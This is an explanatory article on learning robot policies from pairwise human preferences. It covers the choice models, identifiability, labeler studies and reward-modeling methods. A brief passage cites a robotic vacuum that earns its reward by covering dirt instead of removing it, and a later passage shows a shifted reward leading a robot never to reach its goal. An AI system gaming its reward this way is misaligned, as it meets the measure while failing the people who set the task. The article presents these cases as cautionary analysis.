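# Learning policies from pairwise preferences instead of numeric rewards

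## What does it mean to learn a policy from comparisons?

Preference-based reinforcement learning is the study of how a machine can learn to act when its only feedback is which of two behaviors was better. It grew out of ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error using a numeric score. In the preference-based version, a person instead watches two attempts and picks the better one. From many such picks, the program has to work out both what the person wants and how to do it. The idea is also useful outside robotics, because a designer who has no formula for a good-looking image or a pleasant sound can still point to the better of two.

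### The decision problem

At each instant, a robot learning to walk across a room is in some *state*, which includes its joint angles, speed and body tilt. It takes an *action*, here a set of motor torques, and ends up in a new state. A foot may slip, so the same torques can lead to different states. The problem therefore includes *transition probabilities*, the chance of each next state given the current state and action. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions when the robot follows a policy until it reaches the far wall or falls over. A *segment* is a short piece of a trajectory, such as two seconds of walking.

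Ordinary reinforcement learning adds a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each state. For example, it might give one point for every ten centimeters forward, minus a penalty for the energy used. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory or segment. Many papers shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but the plain sum is enough here. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return, averaged over slips and starting positions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) sets out this framework in full.

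The weakness of numeric rewards is that someone has to choose the numbers, and a poor choice can teach the wrong behavior. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner that is rewarded once all the dirt is gone. Because it observes dirt only through a camera, it may earn the reward by covering the dirt up. The preference-based version of the problem keeps the states, actions and transitions but replaces the numeric reward signal with a *labeler*. The labeler may be a person or, in many experiments, a program that answers from a hidden reward function. The learner sends the labeler a *query*, a request to compare two outcomes, and receives a single bit indicating which one the labeler prefers.

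### From returns to probabilities

People do not always answer the same question the same way, so the theory treats each answer as random. The *pairwise preference probability* P(A ≻ B) is the chance that the labeler picks A over B. If there are no ties, P(A ≻ B) and P(B ≻ A) add up to one.

By itself this is only a table with an entry for every pair, and knowing some entries would reveal nothing about the others. The standard way to connect them is to assume that each behavior has a hidden score *u*, and that only the difference between two scores matters:

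$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\big(u(A) - u(B)\big)$$

The function Φ is called the *link function*. It must increase with the difference in scores and satisfy Φ(x) = 1 − Φ(−x), so that two behaviors with equal scores each win half the time.

The *Bradley–Terry model* takes the logistic function as its link. When the score is the return R, as it usually is in this field, the model reads

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

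Suppose one walk has a return of 3 and another a return of 2. The difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that the labeler picks the better walk. Adding 10 to both returns leaves this probability unchanged, but doubling them to 6 and 4 raises it to 0.88. A learner uses the formula in reverse, searching for the rewards that make the labeler's actual picks most probable.

An older model, from the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, uses a Gaussian curve where Bradley–Terry uses a logistic one. It assumes that a person perceives each item's true value plus an error that varies from one look to the next, and picks whichever item seems better at that moment. In the simplest case, the errors are independent and Gaussian with the same standard deviation σ. The probability of preferring A to B is then the cumulative Gaussian function of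 (u(A) − u(B))/(σ√2), which is 0.76 for scores of 3 and 2 and σ = 1. Kaufmann and colleagues' survey explains that the same model gives the Bradley–Terry formula if the errors instead have a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve.

Once the scales match, the two curves never differ by more than about 0.01, so a realistic number of human answers is unlikely to distinguish them. The logistic version is preferred mostly for convenience, since its formula and gradient are easy to compute. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) reviews more principled arguments for it and adds a proof that, under plausible constraints, Bradley–Terry is the simplest model of paired comparisons by an explicit measure of simplicity.

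This approach makes two assumptions about people. The first is that labelers judge a segment by its return, which *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) disputes. The second is that a single score per behavior can represent their preferences. This fails if the preferences are cyclic, meaning that a labeler prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which cycles can occur because a labeler prefers whichever robot is better on two out of three of position, speed and stability.

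### What comparisons leave undetermined

The sums above show that comparisons cannot determine the zero point of the reward. Returns of 3 and 2 produce the same answers as returns of 13 and 12, so more data will not help. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, a Bradley–Terry reward model converges to the true reward up to an additive constant.

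Comparisons alone don't determine the scale of the rewards either, though this is less obvious. Doubling the returns changed the probability from 0.73 to 0.88, but that calculation assumed a fixed noise level for the labeler. Suppose we multiply the difference in returns by a coefficient β, which is high for a consistent labeler and near zero for one who answers almost at random. Returns of 3 and 2 with β = 2 then give 0.88, as do returns of 6 and 4 with β = 1, so we can't tell a careful labeler with weak preferences from a careless one with strong preferences. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, nobody can recover β without calibrating on a task whose rewards are already known. Most papers set β to 1, which measures reward in units of the labeler's noise. Thurstone similarly called the origin of his scale arbitrary and used the spread of one specimen's perceived values as the unit.

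For many purposes, the scale and offset of the rewards don't matter. Doubling every reward doubles every return and doesn't change the ranking of policies. Adding a constant c to the reward at every step raises the return of an L-step trajectory by cL, so if all trajectories have the same length, every return rises by the same amount and the ranking is again unchanged.

When episodes vary in length, adding a constant to the reward at every step can change which policy is best. Suppose a robot has to reach a door and gets a reward of −1 for each step. A direct route of 5 steps has a return of −5 and a detour of 20 steps has a return of −20, so the direct route is better. If we add 2 to the reward at every step, the direct route has a return of 5 and the detour 20, and the best policy is never to reach the door. Yet a labeler who compares four-step segments gives the same answers under both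 reward functions, because the change adds 8 to every segment's return. Knox and colleagues make this argument with a small grid world, and the problem also appeared in their experiments. On grid tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal, learning under the return-based model did very badly until they added a stopgap correction, with both human and synthetic preferences. They suspect that this is part of the reason why researchers so often make every episode the same length.

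Adding a constant to every step's reward goes undetected here only because the segments are equally long. If the labeler compared the whole 5-step walk with the whole 20-step walk, adding 2 per step would shift the difference between them by 30 and change the answers. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that if the noise level is known and the labeler compares fragments of every length, including empty ones, infinitely many answers determine the reward of every possible step, including where zero lies. An empty fragment has a return of exactly zero, so it provides the missing reference point. A person probably couldn't answer "was this step better than nothing?" very consistently, so the theorem is best read as an explanation of where the ambiguity comes from.

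A perfectly reliable labeler can be less informative than one who makes mistakes, because a labeler who always picks the higher return reveals only the order of the returns. Knox and colleagues give an example in which a safe action earns 0 and a gamble has even odds of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases the labeler prefers the win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss, so the answers are the same even though the right policy is different. Bradley–Terry noise can distinguish the two cases in principle, because the frequency of mistakes depends on the size of the gap between returns. In practice, this would take a very large number of comparisons. At β = 1, the labeler would wrongly choose the safe outcome over the win about once in 60,000 tries when the prize is 11, and about once in 8,000 when it is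 9. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* accordingly recommends comparing items whose rewards are fairly close.

### What the labeler compares, and to what end

So far the labeler has compared stretches of walking, but a query can also compare single actions or whole trajectories. Wirth and colleagues weigh these options by how they divide the work between labeler and learner. To say whether the robot should now bend its left knee or its right, the labeler must foresee how the rest of the walk will go, while the learner need only take the preferred action in each state. Whole trajectories are easier to judge, since anyone can see which robot fell, but the learner has to find out which of several hundred actions caused the fall, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem. Short segments are a compromise and the most common choice. However, two segments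 may begin in different postures, and the labeler's answer may then reflect the starting position more than anything the robot did.

Comparing actions and comparing trajectories are formally the same problem, because two actions taken from the same state are two one-step trajectories. A labeler can also compare finished products, such as two images or two sounds. The score then applies to the whole product, since there are no steps to divide the credit among.

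Making a finished product, such as a picture, usually has a different aim from learning a policy. A walking policy has to work in states that no labeler judged, such as on a wet floor or after a stumble. Someone who wants one good picture needs to find only one good point in a space of possibilities, so how the method would score the rest hardly matters. That space is often the *latent space* of a generative model, the space of numeric vectors that the model turns into images, sounds or other outputs. Nearby vectors tend to produce similar outputs, so a person can steer a search through the space just by saying which of two pictures is better.

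The two aims overlap, since a policy with adjustable parameters is itself a point in a space. The labeler can compare whole policies by judging the trajectories they produce, and the search is then for the policy that wins. This makes the task a *dueling bandit*, the problem of repeatedly choosing two options and seeing only which one wins. The drawback, which Wirth and colleagues point out for one early method of this kind, is that answers about one pair of policies don't help with the next pair, so the labeler has to make a great many comparisons.

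### Early history

Statistical methods for learning from comparisons are decades older than their use in robotics. Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that no instrument can measure, and his examples were lifted weights, shades of gray, handwriting specimens and children's drawings. In the 1920s, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo developed what is now called the Bradley–Terry model to rate chess players in incomplete tournaments. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, after whom it is named, arrived at it again in 1952. Bradley's later review, *Paired Comparisons*, lists food technology, marketing research and sports competition as the main applications. In all of these, people judge a fixed set of items, such as wines or teams, and the task is to rank them.

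Learning to act is harder because the learner produces the items being compared, and should produce better ones as it learns. Akrour and colleagues and, independently, Cheng and colleagues introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011, and within a year there were several different versions. Wirth and colleagues describe three of them. Akrour and colleagues represented each trajectory by a list of features and fitted a weighted sum of those features that ranked the preferred trajectories higher. Fürnkranz and colleagues (2012) started trajectories with each available action in a sample of states, had the labeler compare the results, and trained a classifier for every pair of actions; the policy then took the action with the most votes. Wilson and colleagues (2012) kept a probability distribution over policies and shifted it toward those whose trajectories were close to the preferred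 ones. This required a sensible measure of distance between trajectories, which is hard to find in many tasks.

The 2017 survey sorts this work by what the learner estimates: a policy, a model of which action beats which, or a numeric utility. Estimating a utility, known as reward modeling, soon became the dominant approach. Many papers now use the term reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Kaufmann and colleagues treat as the broader category because it also includes corrections, ratings and advice in words.

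### Four routes

Current methods turn a labeler's answers into behavior in one of four ways. The learner can fit a reward model, a function whose scores predict the labeler's picks, and then run ordinary reinforcement learning on those scores, as Christiano and colleagues did with deep neural networks in 2017. It can skip the reward model and update the policy directly, making preferred behavior more probable and rejected behavior less so. It can set up a game between policies and look for one that no rival beats more than half the time, as Colaço Carr and colleagues do. This approach makes sense even when no single score fits the preferences. When the goal is one good design or image, the learner can ignore states and transitions and run a black-box search, using the answers so far to decide which two candidates to show next.

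## When are comparisons better feedback than scores, and how reliable are they?

All four routes start from a labeler's answers, so it matters whether a comparison is the right thing to ask for and whether people's answers fit the models' assumptions.

When labelers score one walk at a time out of ten instead of comparing two, they use the scale differently. One labeler's 7 may be another's 5, and the same person may become stricter over an afternoon. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) cites a 2011 tutorial by Tsukida and Gupta, *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data*, on such calibration problems. Comparisons avoid most of these problems because a generous labeler is generous to both options. They don't help if what the labeler wants changes, as can happen during a search for an image.

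A comparison gives less information than a score. An answer with two possible values carries at most one bit, while a whole-number score from 0 to 100 could carry up to 6.7 bits. A single comparison also doesn't show whether the winner was slightly or vastly better, or whether either option was any good. For example, a labeler who sees two robots fall over can pick the better attempt but can't report that both failed.

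### Scores and comparisons from crowd workers

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) points out that the argument that scores are at least as useful as comparisons assumes both contain the same kind of noise. The argument is that anyone can turn two scores into a comparison by checking which is higher, and processing data cannot add information, a result known in information theory as the data-processing inequality.

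Shah and colleagues tested that assumption with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small jobs for pay. Each task went to 100 workers, who earned 20 cents and were randomly given either a scoring or a comparison version. In one task, for example, the scoring group estimated the distance between two cities, while the comparison group picked which of two pairs of cities was farther apart. The researchers then converted the scores into comparisons and counted the errors.

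| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring, after conversion | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
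| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Direct comparison had a lower error rate than scoring on all seven tasks, by 2 to 29 percentage points. Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so for those two tasks an "error" means a disagreement between workers. People evidently don't decide which cities are farther apart by estimating both distances and subtracting. Comparison also saved time, which is less surprising because comparing two items takes one choice, while scoring them takes two numbers.

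Comparisons may still be worse feedback than scores even when people make fewer errors, because each comparison carries less information. Shah and colleagues worked out how accurately the best possible method could recover the hidden scores of *d* items from *n* answers. For direct scores with noise of standard deviation σ_c, the average squared error per item is dσ_c²/n. For comparisons that follow Thurstone's model with noise σ_o, it is dσ_o²/n multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the items are relative to the noise. Both errors scale with d/n, so the better method depends on the two noise levels and not on the number of items or answers. The theorem doesn't give a usable threshold, because its upper and lower bounds on the error from comparisons differ by a factor of at least 400,000.

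For the three tasks that allowed it, Shah and colleagues repeatedly drew five workers from each group and estimated the hidden values from their answers, rescaling all values to run from −1 to 1. Comparisons gave about half the squared error of scores on city distances (0.168 against 0.330), somewhat less error on piano notes (0.444 against 0.508), and about the same on spelling mistakes (0.358 against 0.350). They also recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks. The rescaling helps comparisons, which could never yield a distance in miles on their own. The researchers advise collecting a few answers of each kind on items whose true values are known, measuring the noise, and then choosing.

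### Ratings of robot behavior

One drawback of comparing videos is that the labeler has to watch two clips to make each comparison. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023), people instead watched one clip at a time and put it in a class such as "bad" or "good". The learner fits a reward model, sorts the rated clips by predicted return, and sets the class boundaries so that each class holds as many clips as the labeler put there. This accounts for labelers who are harsh or generous overall. Training then adjusts the reward model so that each clip's predicted return falls inside the class the labeler chose.

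Of twenty participants without expertise in the tasks, seven taught a simulated cheetah to run, seven taught a swimmer to swim, and six taught a one-legged hopper to do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes giving ratings and 30 minutes giving comparisons, in random order. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and there were only two rating classes. Participants gave 14.0 ratings per minute, compared with 8.7 comparisons per minute. Since each comparison covers two clips, they got through more clips per minute when comparing. But a two-class rating carries up to one bit, the same as a comparison, so ratings could supply more information per minute.

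The resulting policies differed less. On average, ratings and comparisons trained the cheetah about equally well, and ratings did as well or better with the swimmer. White and colleagues also report that ratings consistently did better among the three most successful users of each robot, and in single runs labeled by one author. Neither result is strong evidence, because the researchers picked the best users afterwards and the author knew which method was new. In a questionnaire, participants described comparisons as more demanding and more discouraging, though they liked the two methods equally.

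These findings are compatible with those from Mechanical Turk, because choosing between "good" and "bad" is easier than picking a number on a fine scale. When one author rated cheetah clips using two to eight classes, three to seven worked better than two or eight. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) treated ratings purely as an ordering. Its method matched or beat earlier rating-based and preference-based methods on standard simulated robots, with both human and simulated ratings. Christiano and colleagues tested scores against comparisons in 2017, though with synthetic labels.

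These experiments don't resolve two weaknesses of ratings. People may apply the classes less consistently as they tire, a question White and colleagues leave for future work. Ratings also can't show which of two clips in the same class is better, which becomes a problem once most of the robot's attempts are good. White and colleagues' suggestion to start with ratings and switch to comparisons for refinement seems sensible.

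### What people compare

There is a clear correct answer when workers judge distances, but it is less clear what makes one segment of robot behavior better than another. The *return-based model*, the Bradley–Terry formula with returns as the scores, assumes that people compare only the rewards collected within each segment.

The model ignores where each segment began and the situation in which it left the robot. Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead judge how close each action came to the best one available. Let V\*(s) be the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from state s onward, and let Q\*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The difference Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s) is the action's *advantage*, which is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. The *advantage-based choice model* adds up the advantages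 in each segment and compares the totals:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(D(A) - D(B))}}, \qquad D(A) = \sum_t \big[Q^*(s_t, a_t) - V^*(s_t)\big]$$

If actions have no random effects, most of the terms cancel and D(A) equals R(A) + V\*(end state) − V\*(start state). This is the segment's return plus the amount by which the segment raised or lowered the best future return the robot can expect.

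The two models can rank the same segments in opposite orders. Suppose a robot in a corridor is trying to reach a door. Each step earns a reward of −2 if it lands on carpet and −1 otherwise. The robot faces two carpet tiles, then one bare tile, then the door, so the best possible return from here is −6. In segment A, the robot takes two steps backward over bare floor. In segment B, it takes two steps forward over the carpet.

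Segment A has a return of −2 and segment B a return of −4, so the return-based model gives a probability of 0.88 that the labeler prefers walking away from the door. But after segment A, the robot is 8 points from the door instead of 6, so its total advantage is −2 − 8 + 6 = −4. After segment B, it is only 2 points away, so its total advantage is −4 − 2 + 6 = 0. The advantage-based model therefore gives a probability of 0.98 that the labeler prefers walking toward the door, as most people surely would. Knox and colleagues give a more dramatic example, in which one car speeds toward a brick wall and another escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second car has lost any reward, because the first hasn't hit the wall yet.

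The models also differ when luck is involved. Under the return-based model, people tend to prefer a segment in which someone buys a lottery ticket and wins, while under the advantage-based model they treat the purchase as a bad decision whatever the result. This makes advantage-based answers more informative about what to do. In the earlier gamble, a perfectly reliable labeler who compared returns gave the same answers for a prize of 9 and a prize of 11. One who compared advantages would rank the gamble below the safe action when the prize is 9 and above it when the prize is 11. Knox and colleagues prove that infinitely many advantage-based answers, covering every pair of segments, always determine which policies are optimal, even if the labeler makes no mistakes. The model's weakness is that it assumes people can recognize a good decision, which is less likely in a task they don't know well.

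Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by teaching Mechanical Turk workers a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid and asking them to compare pairs of short segments. A van earned 50 dollars for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and paid 1 or 2 dollars per move depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Each worker compared 40 to 50 pairs. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

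The advantage-based model predicted these answers better, with an average log loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the return-based model and 0.69 for a coin flip. Neither model predicted individual answers well, since these losses correspond to giving a person's actual choice a probability of about 0.57 and 0.54, respectively. A second test gives more convincing evidence for the advantage-based model: among pairs with the same difference in return, people still tended to choose the segment that left the van in a better position relative to its start.

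The choice of model mattered most when data were scarce. With training sets of about 18 to 90 answers, reward functions fitted with the advantage-based model led to near-optimal driving more often than those fitted with the return-based model. With about 180 or more answers, both models always led to near-optimal driving. However, Knox and colleagues had collected part of the data specifically to improve the return-based model's performance, and without that part, that model did worse than random driving. The advantage-based model is harder to use because every candidate reward function has its own V\* and Q\*, which the researchers had to approximate using a set of policies prepared in advance.

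Both models compare sums over steps, so it is easy to fit the wrong one without noticing. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people compare advantages but the learner assumes they compare returns. The fitted "reward" is then an estimate of the advantage. Maximizing it can still produce an optimal policy, because an optimal policy collects an advantage of zero at every step and no policy can collect more. But comparisons between segments of equal length leave an additive constant undetermined, and if that constant is positive, a robot may again collect more reward by never reaching the door. Contrastive preference learning starts from the advantage-based model and fits a policy directly.

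### Training people to fit the model

If people don't answer as the model assumes, one can change the model or change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people answer, again with the delivery game. They tried to influence how people turned what they wanted into a choice, without changing what they wanted.

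In their first experiment, 39 people saw each segment's return displayed next to it, 43 saw how far each segment fell short of optimal, and 42 saw neither number. Both displays moved answers toward the intended model and produced better reward functions. This shows that people can be influenced, but the method isn't practical, since anyone who could compute those numbers would already have the reward function.

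The next experiment taught people to calculate one of the two quantities, with ten people per group. Each group's answers moved toward the model it was taught. Training in the advantage-based model also improved the reward functions learned from the answers, but training in the return-based model made them worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to what return comparisons leave undetermined. New groups of ten then learned the rule in the delivery game and judged a different game about a spaceship. Only the return-based training had a significant effect on their answers, and the researchers suspect that the advantage-based calculation tired people. However, untrained people's answers already fitted the advantage-based model better than the return-trained group's answers fitted the return-based one.

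The simplest intervention was to reword the question, with nine people per group. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers slightly, but statistically significantly, toward the return-based model. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" did not significantly change how well answers fitted the advantage-based model. However, both rewordings led to near-optimal policies more often. In a version of the game with random teleportation, the effects were weaker, and one question moved people toward a model it wasn't designed for.

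Most of these groups were very small, and the significance tests compare individual answers, so ten people count as up to 500 observations. Everyone had learned an explicit list of rewards beforehand, so it is unclear how well this would work for someone with only a vague idea of what a graceful walk looks like.

### Synthetic labelers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a program that answers from a hidden reward function. Since the reward function is known to the experimenter, they can also measure exactly how good the resulting policy is. The simplest synthetic labeler always picks the segment with the higher return. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark that adds one human failing at a time:

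- The noisy labeler follows the Bradley–Terry model, so it makes more errors when returns are close.
- The mistaken labeler reverses 10% of its answers at random, however obvious the right answer.
- The skipping labeler gives no answer if neither segment reaches a minimum return.
- The indifferent labeler declares a tie if the returns are close.
- The short-sighted labeler gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it, so the last seven steps of a 50-step segment count for more than half the total.

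Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and PrefPPO, two methods that train a policy on a fitted reward model, on two simulated walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Wrong answers did the most damage, and both methods often performed poorly with the noisy and mistaken labelers. Softening the labels, so that the learner never treats an answer as certain, barely helped. Skips and ties were mostly harmless, and on the harder walking task, with a four-legged robot, they led to better results than perfect answers did. A plausible reason is that a perfect labeler picks a winner even when two segments are nearly identical, which pushes the reward model to exaggerate a trivial difference.

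Lee and colleagues draw no conclusion about the short-sighted labeler. It probably does little harm in steady walking, because the end of a segment looks much like the beginning. It should matter more in tasks where an early action decides the outcome. Collecting more answers wouldn't help, because the errors are all in the same direction.

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) write in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* that most robotics research on human preferences gets its labels from a hidden reward function instead of people because of the cost, apart from some informal demonstrations. They cite four papers but give no count, so the exact share is uncertain.

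This practice leaves much untested. B-Pref's labelers all judge segments only by their rewards, though some weight those rewards unevenly. The people in the delivery game also cared about where a segment led, so a method could do well on the benchmark and badly with people. Experiments with B-Pref's labelers also can't show how answers change as people tire, how long an answer takes, or what happens when a person has no settled preference.

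### Comparing groups of behaviors

People can give more feedback in the same time by judging many clips at once. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) built an interface that groups a robot's recent attempts by similarity of movement and displays the clusters in a circular chart. The user selects two groups, removes any clips that don't belong, and says which group is better. The program converts this judgment into pairwise labels. For groups of eight and five clips, it creates eight pairs, with every clip in at least one of them. The researchers had tried using all 40 possible pairs, but the policies often stopped improving at a mediocre level.

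Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning tried both the group interface and the usual pairwise one, in varying order. They had 21 minutes with each to teach the simulated hopper to move to the right, with height as a tiebreaker. The group interface produced 86.7% more pairwise labels on average, but one verdict on two groups creates several labels, so this figure doesn't measure the increase in judgments. Its labels were also slightly more accurate, with 10.8% contradicting the true reward, compared with 12.8% for ordinary comparisons. Both error rates are close to that of B-Pref's mistaken labeler.

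The policies trained through the group interface earned an average reward of 1,043, against 648 for ordinary comparisons, and were better in seven of the ten sessions. Kompatscher and colleagues don't claim statistical significance with so few people. Their headline improvement of 69% comes from synthetic labelers on six tasks. The labeler that simulated their interface used the true rewards to choose which groups to compare, which no user could do. When every method had the same number of pairwise labels, the simulated interface's lead over ordinary comparisons was no longer significant, and comparing groups chosen by the algorithm did worse than comparing single clips. So most of the benefit seems to come from collecting more labels and choosing the groups well. Participants found the group interface more efficient and more useful, but harder to use. Even the participant who used it to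 train the study's best policy called ordinary comparisons less mentally demanding.

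## How does a reward model fitted to comparisons train a policy?

Reward modeling began on small problems, where someone could list the important features of a trajectory by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled it up to deep neural networks, video games and simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. Many later methods keep that paper's design and change one or two pieces.

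### The training loop

The policy and the reward model are both neural networks, and they train side by side:

1. The policy acts in a simulator, and the program records its trajectories.
2. The program cuts segments of one to two seconds from the trajectories and arranges them in pairs.
3. A person watches the two clips in each pair and picks the better one, declares a tie, or answers "can't tell".
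4. The program refits the reward model to the answers it has so far.
5. The reward model scores every step the policy takes, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total. Then the loop starts again.

In practice, these processes run at the same time. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons used behavior from an untrained policy with random weights. After that, the program requested comparisons less often as training went on, reaching half the initial rate by two million steps.

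The instructions told labelers to "select the one in which better things happen" and to judge only what they saw in the clip. This wording pushes people toward comparing returns, much like one of the reworded questions that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later tried in the delivery game.

To fit the reward model, let R̂(A) be the sum of its scores over segment A, and let P̂(A ≻ B) be the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives for those sums. The program looks for the network weights that minimize the *cross-entropy loss*:

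$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{(A,B)} \Big[\mu_A \log \hat P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log \hat P(B \succ A)\Big]$$

If the labeler picked A, μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0, so the loss is small when the model gave that choice a high probability. If the labeler called a tie, both are ½, and the loss pulls the two predicted returns together. The program drops pairs that the labeler couldn't judge.

Christiano and colleagues added several refinements. Bradley–Terry implies that people almost never err when one clip is far better, but real people sometimes press the wrong key however obvious the answer. The model therefore assumes that 10% of answers are random:

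$$\hat P(A \succ B) = 0.05 + 0.9 \cdot \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(A) - \hat R(B))}}$$

They also trained an ensemble of reward networks, usually three, each on its own random resample of the answers, and averaged their normalized scores. Disagreement between the networks also helped to choose queries. For each network, they held out about 37% of the data to check for overfitting. If a network predicted the held-out answers much worse than its training answers, the program increased a penalty on large weights.

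The program shifts and rescales the rewards to have a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation before using them to train the policy. Shifting the rewards is harmless here because no episode ended early. Christiano and colleagues had removed early endings for a different reason. They wanted the labels to be the only guidance, and ending an episode whenever the robot falls over would also reveal that falling matters.

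### One update by hand

A reward model with two weights illustrates the effect of a single answer. It predicts a segment's return as w₁ times the distance covered in meters plus w₂ times the number of stumbles. In segment A, the robot covers 2 meters and stumbles once, so its feature sums are (2, 1). In segment B, it covers 1 meter and stumbles three times, so its feature sums are (1, 3). The labeler prefers A.

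Both weights start at zero, so both predicted returns are zero and the model gives A a probability of 0.50. Leaving out the allowance for random answers, the gradient step of size 1 that lowers the loss is

$$\Delta w = \big(1 - \hat P(A \succ B)\big)\,\big[(2,1) - (1,3)\big] = 0.5 \times (1, -2) = (0.5, -1)$$

With the new weights, A has a return of 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 0 and B has a return of 0.5 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −2.5. The difference is 2.5, and the predicted probability that the labeler prefers A rises from 0.50 to 0.92.

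The factor 1 − P̂ is larger when the model assigned a lower probability to the labeler's answer. It is now only 0.08, so a second step on the same pair would move the weights by (0.08, −0.15). If the returns differ by 8 and the labeler picks the worse clip by mistake, the factor is almost 1 and the update is large. With the 10% allowance, the factor falls to about 0.006, and the mistake barely changes the weights.

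The weight on stumbles moved twice as far as the weight on distance only because the two clips differed more in stumbles. The labeler may have cared only about distance. Other comparisons can correct the weights if they include clips in which distance and stumbles aren't correlated.

### Results in 2017

Christiano and colleagues trained policies on eight simulated robot tasks with 700 human labels per task, and the policies performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. Contractors who knew nothing about the method gave most of the labels, taking three to five seconds each. On every task but one, human labels were between half as efficient and just as efficient as synthetic ones. The exception was a four-legged robot called Ant, where people did clearly better than the synthetic labeler, apparently because they were instructed to prefer a robot that was standing upright. Each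 human result comes from a single run, and one of the researchers labeled two of the eight tasks, so small differences between human and synthetic labels mean little.

Policies trained with 1,400 synthetic labels did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the fitted reward gives credit to whatever usually comes before success, which makes it easier to learn from. In the reviews that the machine learning conference NIPS posted with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), one reviewer called the result highly unexpected and found a similar explanation unsatisfying. Another suspected that people judge clips by something closer to long-run value than to reward, which is roughly what Knox and colleagues later found. That could explain why human labels worked better than synthetic ones on Ant, but not why synthetic labels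 worked better than the true reward, since the synthetic labeler compared returns exactly.

The seven Atari games were harder and took 5,500 human labels each. Training on human labels often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer synthetic labels. In the racing game Enduro, training on human labels worked better than training on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress toward passing a car, while random exploration rarely gets past one. In Qbert, the policy trained on human labels never cleared the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

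The method is most useful where no reward function exists. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, made in under an hour. A two-legged "cheetah" learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. The researchers made these comparisons themselves and judged the results by eye.

They then removed parts of the method one at a time, using synthetic labels:

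- Replacing the clips with single frames made learning much worse on the robot tasks. A longer clip was more informative than a short one, though less informative per frame.
- Fitting the reward model to the segments' true returns, instead of to comparisons, also did much worse on the robot tasks. The likely reason is that the rewards varied widely in size, which makes them hard to predict. On Atari, where the program had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.
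- Collecting all the labels at the start of training led to poor and sometimes bizarre behavior.

The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would gain little. But those labels take about five hours of watching clips, which is still a lot for a person who wants to teach a robot at home.

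### Fewer labels with PEBBLE

Christiano and colleagues' method needed much of its experience because it used *on-policy* reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn from what the current policy has just done and then discard that experience. This is wasteful, but it is safe when the reward model keeps changing, because no outdated scores remain in use. An *off-policy* algorithm keeps its past experience and learns from it repeatedly, but each stored step carries a score from whichever reward model was current at the time.

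*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) rescores all stored experience every time the reward model changes, so the policy can learn from old experience using current rewards. If an early model gave a lurching step a reward of 0.4 and the latest one gives it −0.2, the stored reward becomes −0.2.

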